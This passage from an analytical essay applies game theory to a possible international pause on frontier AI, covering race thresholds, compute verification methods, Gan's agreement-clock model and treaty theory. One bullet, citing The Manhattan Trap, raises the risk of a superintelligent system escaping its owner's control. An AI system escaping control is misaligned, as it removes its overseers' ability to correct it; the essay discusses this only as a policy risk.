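| **A races** | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.125, 0.125 |

This is a trust game, since each state does best by copying the other. The trust is fragile because, by the formula, A should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that B will. A gains little from a joint pause and loses a lot if it pauses alone. If C were 5, A would need to be only about 20 per cent sure.

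The values of C at which states change their minds are the model's four thresholds, two for the leader and two for the laggard. Let p be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a state that races. A state pauses in response to a pause if:

C ≥ W × p × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

It pauses even when the rival races if:

C ≥ s × W × p × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

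When the states are level, p is 0.5 and B is 1.5. The first threshold is then 0.5 × 0.777 / 0.15 − 1, or about 1.59, and the second is about 8.86.

| Situation | State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Either | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Leader | Below 0 | 1.35 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Laggard | 3.56 | 16.4 |
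| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | Either | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | Either | 0.76 | 2.16 |

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, C is too low to restrain either state, so both race. For level states in the first row, this happens when C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in Trust, where a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria. Above 8.86, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

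The fourth world, Subversion, requires one side to be ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and C still at 2, the leader is above both of its thresholds and pauses, while the laggard is below both of its own and races. The laggard would have a 12 per cent chance of winning if both paused, but racing alone raises this to 38 per cent. The leader could race too, but it is better off accepting a smaller chance of a safe win. A leader's restraint therefore does not always encourage its rival to pause.

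Sharing the benefits could make the laggard prefer to pause too, which in this example would happen if the winner's advantage fell below about 0.66. This fits the finding in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) that a laggard facing a moderately adversarial leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The thresholds fall in the last two rows of the table because there is less to gain from racing. A lower W makes winning worth less, and a higher σ makes cutting corners less likely to lead to a win.

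These numbers are less reliable than they look. The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers about bad outcomes from AI in general, and median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5 per cent. Pausing removes all risk in this model by assumption. Under a joint pause, one of the two states still builds superintelligence, but safely, and each has an even chance of being the one that does, so the pause is worth 0.50. If a joint pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, and a state valued that outcome at only 0.3, the threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 3.2.

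The model also implies more restraint than governments have shown. When the rivals are level, a player who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should pause even if the other does not. Governments that keep going may value the outcomes differently, think the risk is far below 15 per cent, or not decide as a single rational player would.

Two of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition that the model supports. Anyone can check the algebra, but their affiliation is a reason to be careful with the paper's more optimistic claim that rising concern may be bringing a moratorium within reach. The evidence for this is mainly expert statements, opinion polls and government initiatives, including Biden's now-revoked executive order, none of which measures the C on which a government acts.

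### A third choice between pausing and racing

The model by Roussel and colleagues allows only two choices. They suggested adding a third, building with more emphasis on safety, but expected it to be rational only in very specific circumstances. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, uses their payoff formula and adds a middle option with a 5 per cent risk (s = 0.95). The states are level, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 2.2. Each cell shows the payoff of the state choosing the row.

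| | Rival pauses | Rival takes the middle option | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | 0.309 | −0.087 |
| **Middle option** | 0.523 | 0.365 | −0.015 |
| **Race** | 0.425 | 0.351 | 0.095 |

If states could only pause or race, a joint pause would be stable, because a state that raced while its rival paused would get 0.425 instead of 0.500. The middle option makes the pause unstable. A state that moves there alone gets 0.523, because it gains much of the speed of racing at a third of the risk. Its rival then does best by following, which leaves both with 0.365. Neither can do better by changing course alone, and the same is true of two states that are already racing, with 0.095 each.

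Here a pause gives way to something weaker even though neither state has changed its mind about the danger, and both are worse off than if the pause had held. But both are much better off if they both choose the middle option than if they both race, so whether the middle option counts as a failure depends on what would have happened without it.

The result depends on C. A joint pause is stable against a switch to the middle option only if C is at least 2.93. The joint middle option is stable from just above 2.00 up to about 5.16, so the states could settle on a pause, a middle regime or a race if C is between 2.93 and 5.16. When C is exactly 2, as in the earlier example, even the middle option narrowly fails and only a joint race is stable. Smaller shortcuts are even harder to rule out. If states can choose a 1 per cent risk, a joint pause requires a C of about 3.76, and this requirement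 approaches 4 as the available shortcut shrinks towards zero.

The calculation leaves out a great deal, most importantly enforcement. A state gains only 0.023 if it alone moves to the middle option, so a treaty that reliably penalised it by more than that would make the pause stable again. If inspectors caught one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 0.23, nearly a quarter of the value of a safe win. A 5 per cent shortcut may also be harder to detect than an open race.

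Each state also chooses only once here. In reality, a state that expected its rival to notice and follow would weigh a brief gain of 0.023 against a lasting loss of 0.135. Real agreements involve more than two parties, and governments answer to voters and companies at home.

### The dispute over the payoffs

The title of the RAND study suggests that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, but its model allows for both games. Two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each develops it at a baseline speed or an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when this inequality holds:

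(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose the first country to arrive gets a payoff (A) of 10 and the second gets a payoff (B) of 2. A careful country has a 0.25 chance (x) of beating an accelerating one, and both countries suffer a harm (c) if either accelerates. Before subtracting that harm, accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected payoff by 2. If c is 1, both accelerate. If c is 3, both holding back becomes an equilibrium, but both racing remains one too.

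They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Careful development can then be stable even if the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as it brings more benefit in the meantime than accelerating alone would. In the example with a cost of 1, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, this interim advantage needs to be only 0.11. At 50 per cent it must be 1, so restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. The interim advantage is doubtful, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell.

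A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler test. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A state that builds it alone either wins or causes doom. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

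The harm of losing is not part of that test. Once a rival has really stopped, nobody is left to lose to, and the only remaining reason to build is the wish to win. The harm of losing still matters before then, because it makes trusting the wrong rival more damaging.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing disastrous, for three reasons:

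- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see an approaching American breakthrough as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres to stop it. The United States could avoid this if its rivals were unaware of the danger, but then it would have no reason to race. It could also try to hide the project, which would be very difficult at that scale. Or the race could be so close that the rival still hoped to win, which would leave no time for safety.
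- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate the United States as well as its enemies, so victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

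They conclude that the race is a trust game, but they admit that a rational state might still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. If a Chinese superintelligence is as bad as losing control, the United States builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent.

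Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that danger alone does not turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. To account for the risks of a race, they lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1. They also have to reduce the prize for winning, because racing against a country that pauses still has a higher payoff than a joint pause.

Their main argument for doing so is that a small lead may not bring domination. If AI progresses in many steps, a country at step 30 might overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A lead that large is hard to build when rivals can steal models, learn from their outputs or sabotage data centres. A self-improving system could still open a large gap quickly, and they accept that this question is unresolved. Leonard Dung also co-wrote the Roussel paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

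People who consider falling behind China the greater danger argue that winning the race is vital and that a treaty is unrealistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Supporters of this view can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could entrench its rule permanently, and that a democracy would expose everyone to that risk if it paused in return for a promise it couldn't verify. They can also argue that delay postpones medical and economic benefits, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study.

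In Roussel's formula, this disagreement is about C, which measures how much worse catastrophe is than losing, compared with the difference between winning and losing. Someone who thinks permanent totalitarian rule is about as bad as extinction has a C close to zero, so under the formula that person should race in the level examples. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view. When colleagues feared that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

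Commercial interests can influence the argument about China, just as campaigning can influence the argument for a moratorium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has cited the race with China when opposing rules on using copyrighted material.

Even the prospect of a huge catastrophe might not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the fear of coming second removes any value in waiting, and players race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen because the size of a disaster affects a decision only if the decision changes the chance of that disaster. A government convinced that its rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway has little to gain by stopping. In Roussel's model, by contrast, restraint can work because the winner's precautions determine the risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to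 Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Much therefore depends on whether the rival is really racing, and governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' efforts. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German project that failed, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known it would fail. The Soviet Union, by contrast, developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps did not show.

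## How long a pause can be checked and held

A government that pauses AI development has to detect a rival's breakout, meaning a secret or sudden resumption, while it can still respond. The response window is the time it has to react before the breakout becomes decisive. Better inspections help catch a breakout within that window, but the window can shrink as a pause goes on.

### What inspectors would check

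In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them. They concluded that states could already verify a joint project that pools their AI resources, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what happens inside each other's data centres. They based the five-year estimate on pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread a large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

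| What to check | How | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, a register of owners, inspectors who count chips | Smuggled chips and chips with missing records |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, intelligence, visits | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Training runs | Fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a site, with spot checks | Runs below the compute limit or on undeclared chips |
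| Research | Interviews, audits of declared laboratories, whistleblowers | Ideas that researchers can test on few chips |

Chips are the easiest to track because only a few factories can make advanced ones. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would track each chip from the factory to its owner, limit production and exports, and build restrictions into the hardware. For example, a chip might be unable to exceed a set number of operations or to run without a renewed licence. The authors concede that the hardware changes are not ready. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately with simpler methods, by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

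New features on the chips would take several years to spread, and a rival might suspect that the features had a hidden function. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices, for example in the networking equipment. Engineers might design and install these devices within months.

Inspectors also have to find undeclared sites. Satellite images help with the largest ones, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents them as one of several layers of checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders can mostly detect unconcealed sites with computing power equal to at least about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but cannot rule out concealed sites equal to 10,000 to 100,000. At typical efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could repeat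 GPT-4's training in about two months.

Training runs are harder to check than buildings. A data centre that serves customers looks much like one that is training a forbidden model, and its owner does not want a rival government to read its data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around this, which *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also describes:

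1. Inspectors put taps on every cable that carries information into or out of the data centre. The taps compute a short fingerprint of the traffic, and the inspectors receive only the fingerprints.
2. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them. Altered data would give a different fingerprint.
3. A secure facility that both sides accept tests the data and reveals only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work obeyed the rules.

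Random checks can detect a forbidden run even when inspectors examine only a small share of records. Suppose a run leaves traces in 500 records and inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of all records. If they recognise every trace they see, they will miss the run less than 1 per cent of the time.

The taps work only at sites the inspectors know about, and the technology is young. The think tank IFP has recommended that a consortium of government and industry arrange for a fully verifiable data centre to be built. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds such tools, asks governments and AI companies which claims they most want to verify. One possible claim is that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones.

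Research is the hardest to check because a new idea may exist only in a few people's heads. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for finding covert projects, monitoring declared laboratories and chips, or stopping dangerous knowledge from spreading. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up checks on staff fairly quickly but should not base an agreement on these checks alone.

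### Better algorithms and smaller sites

A compute limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 after about 25 months at the slower rate, or less than seven months at the faster one. Inspectors might never find a site of that size. If progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, controls on compute would probably stop working altogether.

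These rates come from years when laboratories experimented freely on ever larger clusters. A pause would presumably lower the rates, but nobody knows by how much.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute. This would keep the rule up to date but make it harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to look for smaller sites, which are the hardest to find.

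Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to do this. A developer can let a finished model spend more compute on each answer, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. A pause enforced only by counting operations in new training runs would miss much of this. Inspectors would also have to monitor how companies use existing models.

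### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long two rival countries would keep paying for inspections. The follower starts six months behind the leader and improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

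Suppose the leader halts alone. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. In this simplified version, if u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, the follower catches up in 12 months. It closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

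The 12-month figure is itself an assumption. Gan took it, along with a lead of four to eight months, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much diffusion would produce it.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the research speed they could support doubles every year. A follower that broke the pause on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.74 months. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

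Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a leader that discovers the breakout in time restarts its own programme, and both countries get 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better for the follower than complying once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent.

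Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from certain to catch it. When the window is 12 months, a detection rate of about 3.2 per cent a month is enough. If the window halves, the rate has to double, and a higher rate costs more. In the example, each country pays 27 times the monthly rate (as a decimal) for inspections. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on them. That buys a rate of about 5.6 per cent a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The window falls below this length at month 18.9.

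| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Detection rate needed per month | Each country's payoff after inspection costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.4% | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% | 0.70 | No |

At month 24, inspections could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

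With this minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much inspection, which would cost far more than either country gains from the agreement.

The date is very sensitive to some of the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month at which both would keep the agreement |
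|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

With half-price inspections, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause is planned to last 36 months. After month 31.8, a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

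In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but relies on its own research. It would catch up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example. An agreement could start only if inspections became cheaper. At half the cost, the window needs to be only 3.45 months.

Greater danger does not always help an agreement either. The payoffs above are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Gan also tries the higher risks implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, with a catastrophe in 80 per cent of races and in 2.3 per cent of cases where both countries keep a 36-month pause. At those risks, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather wait than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it from breaking out. After 6.1 months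 of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, and an agreement becomes possible. It fails again at month 10.4, when the inspections cost too much.

If the risk is lower and a race ends in catastrophe 28 per cent of the time, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the technology, and the inspection cost is also invented. The model fixes the follower's response window at 12 months, although a leader could also use its growing stock of chips to cheat. If the follower's window shrinks too, the date can fall from 18.9 to 12.4. But doubling the time AI takes to go from automating coding to surpassing human scientists hardly changes the date.

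The general result is more believable than the numbers. If chips keep accumulating and nothing else changes, a secret programme can catch up faster late in a pause than at the start. Negotiators who want a long pause would then have to limit compute growth, make inspections cheaper, or tighten them over time.

### The current American lead

Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models fall on both sides of Gan's six months. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026).

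How long a pause could last depends heavily on which of these figures is used. A rough calculation, which is not in Gan's paper, applies the simplified formula to each lead with the same diffusion rate. If the United States halted with a lead of six and a half months, China would catch up after about 15 months. With a three-month lead, China would catch up after about 3.8 months. That is well short of the 6.89 months needed for an agreement at Gan's normal inspection cost, but just long enough for one to start at half that cost.

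Both estimates compare models that anyone can download with models that companies sell. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer. The gap in test scores also does not measure how much of China's progress comes from copying. If most of it does, an American halt would slow China too. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes this argument in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and it is one reason he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

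### Plan A and a draft treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer slowdown than Gan's example. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by someone who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how each country would check the other. The countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and then move almost all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which auditors from the other country could inspect. The planners estimate that the countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would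 need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

Gan's 12 months is the time a cheat needs to pass the leader's frozen level, while the planners' decade is their estimate of the time it needs to win, so the two figures don't conflict. In Gan's own example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, even though it waits the full 36 months before restarting. Gan's figure therefore matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, perhaps because the country in front could use it to attack.

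Plan A also tries to deal with the chips that accumulate during the slowdown. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's new data centres. It could use kill switches. Alternatively, the countries could build the data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would not start a world war. Either method would remove much of the extra compute that makes a late breakout so fast, provided the other side noticed the breakout in time and was willing to act.

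Other parts of the plan may shorten the response window. Companies would have to publish nearly everything about how they train models, partly so that other companies and countries could catch up. Kokotajlo expects this to improve safety research and make dangerous practices easier to spot. But it would also give a covert project more to copy, and Gan finds that rivals have less time to respond when they are more alike. Halving diffusion in Gan's model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so faster diffusion would presumably shorten it.

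The planners expect checking to be cheap. Kokotajlo's interview puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and later costs at 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. But they give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

Even its supporters do not want the arrangement to last for many decades. *Introducing Plan A* warns that treaties collapse, that hidden chips keep working, and that better algorithms may eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university hardware. But the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned to make stronger AI safe. The countries would then have to maintain the agreement when compliance was hardest to check.

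*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is stricter about algorithms. Under its proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations in a training run and track chips to enforce the limit. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications.

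Plan A publishes new methods and controls the chips that run them, whereas the treaty tries to stop researchers from discovering some of those methods. If the research ban worked, the compute limit would stay useful for longer. But inspectors are least able to see research, so a government could reasonably doubt that its rival was obeying the ban.

### Whether a pause can be verified at all

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs paper that opposes a pause, "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world economy. The paper also points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington restricting exports of advanced chips.

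Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can count chips and check what a data centre does with them without understanding the model. Data centres are also hard to hide because they are large and need a great deal of power. The SMIC example shows that a country struggles to keep chips from another by restricting its own exports, but under a treaty, China would have agreed to let inspectors into SMIC's factories.

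The critics are right about the present, but if the five-year estimate from Harack and colleagues is sound, their claim that verification is impossible is too strong for large training runs. The claim is more persuasive for small sites and research, which better algorithms could make more important.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), whose work Gan summarises, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure each side that the other is complying can also threaten security. Inspections that reveal where a country keeps its chips would give a rival targets for missiles or cyberattacks, and records of what the chips do could expose military secrets.

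Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment and running the most delicate checks in a neutral facility where neither side can see the data. Fingerprinting has the same purpose. These methods reduce the problem, but a government still has to trust that its rival has not tampered with them.

Gan's inspection cost includes only resources, not the loss of secrecy. If governments minded that loss as much as the expense, the total burden would double and the agreement in Gan's main example would never begin.

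## Why agreements that many can accept ask for little

Negotiating the terms of a pause can weaken it before any inspections begin, even if every government intends to comply. A government that wants a strict pause has to win over others that want a mild one or none, and the easiest way to do that is to ask for less. Political scientists and economists developed most of the theory behind this by studying fisheries, pollution, trade and arms control.

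### The least willing party

Suppose three countries would accept a halt of at most twelve, six and two months respectively. If all three must consent, the halt will last two months. In 1980 Arild Underdal, a political scientist who studied fishing in the north-east Atlantic, called this the law of the least ambitious programme. He wrote that where all significant parties must agree, they will adopt only measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

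Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, identify three assumptions behind the law: a decision needs the consent of every state it binds, governments weigh the consequences rationally, and each government cares only about its own gains. In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law to cover only the parties that an agreement needs. If the two-month country in the example cannot build frontier AI, the other two can leave it out and halt for six months. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

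Money and pressure can also persuade a reluctant party to agree. In the 1980s Britain resisted European limits on pollution from large power plants. It gave in after other members compensated its allies, which left it isolated.

The most important exception for a pause concerns how the rule ends. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once the sanctions were in force, lifting them required a new vote that any permanent member could also veto, so control passed from the member least willing to impose them to the one most determined to keep them.

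By the same logic, the least willing party decides whether a fixed-term pause begins and whether it is renewed each time it expires. A pause that lasts until all parties agree to lift it instead favours the party that most wants to keep it, but only if the others cannot leave the agreement, and sovereign states usually can.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaty

The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models how many countries would join a treaty if no court or police force could make them. Each country either holds back or carries on. A country that holds back loses c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. If z countries hold back, each of them gets bz − c, and each of the others gets bz.

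Barrett assumes that c is greater than b, so no country gains by holding back alone, but that every country would gain if all held back. These assumptions describe a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

Now let some countries sign a treaty and decide together what is best for them as a group. A group of k members gains from holding back only if kb is at least c, which means that k must be at least c/b. The stable group has the smallest whole number of members that meets this condition:

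- **If a member leaves,** the rest are too few to gain from holding back, so they stop. The leaver loses its share of the benefit and is no better off.
- **If an outsider joins,** it pays c and gets only b in return, so it prefers to stay out.
- **If the group is any larger,** a member can leave without ending the treaty. It saves c and loses only b, so the group shrinks.

Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that holds back loses 2.5 (c) but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 (b). Two members are too few for a treaty, because each would get 2 − 2.5, or −0.5. With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5, or 0.5, and the seven outsiders each get 3 without holding back, for a total gain of 22.5. If all ten held back, each would get 7.5, for a total of 75.

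The next table keeps b at 1 and raises the cost of holding back.

| Cost (c) | Stable number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | No outsiders | 0.5 |

All ten countries join only in the last row, where cooperation gains them little. They stay because the treaty would end if any one left, and the threat to end it is believable because the other nine would lose by continuing. When cooperation is worth a lot, the remaining members would rather keep the treaty than end it to punish a country for leaving. Barrett concludes that all 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. He had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many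 countries share a resource.

### Trading depth for participation

Countries can also restrain themselves partially. Suppose all ten in the first example did 40 per cent of what full restraint requires, with costs and benefits in proportion. Each would get 3. The seven former outsiders would be no worse off, and the three members would go from 0.5 to 3.

A country that quit the shallow treaty while the others stayed in would still gain 0.6, compared with 1.5 under a treaty that demanded full restraint. A milder threat could therefore keep countries in it.

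Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, develops a theory of this trade-off. He somewhat relaxes the usual assumption about rationality and finds that countries will often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty, which everyone joins but which requires less of each country, than with a "narrow but deep" one. The 40 per cent figure above is only an illustration, but it shows why a weak treaty may do more good than any strict treaty that countries would join, and so is not always a failure of bargaining.

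### What a good compliance record proves

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, usually with little enforcement. Some scholars, known as the managerial school, conclude that enforcement matters less than people think. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that countries may comply because the treaties ask little of them. They give the example of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because an orchestra makes few mistakes even after losing 75 per cent of them, without noticing that it has switched to easier music.

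Governments choose which treaties to sign, so a perfect compliance record may show only that a treaty has little depth, meaning that it requires little beyond what the parties would have done anyway.

Deeper treaties also need stronger threats. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

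Downs and colleagues' evidence from arms control is mixed. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Later agreements made much deeper cuts without strong enforcement. But they doubt that these are fair counterexamples, because the Soviet system that had driven the arms race was disappearing.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, leading members of the managerial school, argue that most treaty violations are not deliberate. They blame vague wording, governments that lack the means to comply, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. Because punishment is costly and can start a cycle of retaliation, they prefer to settle disputes, give technical help and make each party's behaviour easier to see. They also doubt that governments would work so hard to negotiate treaties they did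 not expect to constrain them. That is a fair answer to the claim that treaties are empty, but a treaty can constrain governments a little and still be shallow.

Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. A 1978 agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school credits transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because a port can punish a ship for lacking the tanks much more reliably than for a discharge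 nobody saw.

Barrett thinks the dispute mixes up keeping a treaty with joining one. International custom may well make countries keep the promises they sign, but it doesn't oblige them to sign. A threat strong enough to keep a country from leaving a treaty is also strong enough to keep it from cheating, so the hard part is getting countries to join and stay. Treaties may also be weak for domestic reasons. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, find that politicians seeking re-election tend to negotiate treaties that countries may or may not keep.

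Perfect compliance with the White House Accord would prove as little as the orchestra's clean playing, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

### Why a longer future can delay a deal

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows that countries can find it harder to settle the terms of an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Game theorists often say that this expectation makes cooperation easier, because a cheat has more to lose, and Fearon agrees that it makes an agreement easier to enforce.

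In his model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives in. If neither gives in immediately, the average delay is:

T = g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))

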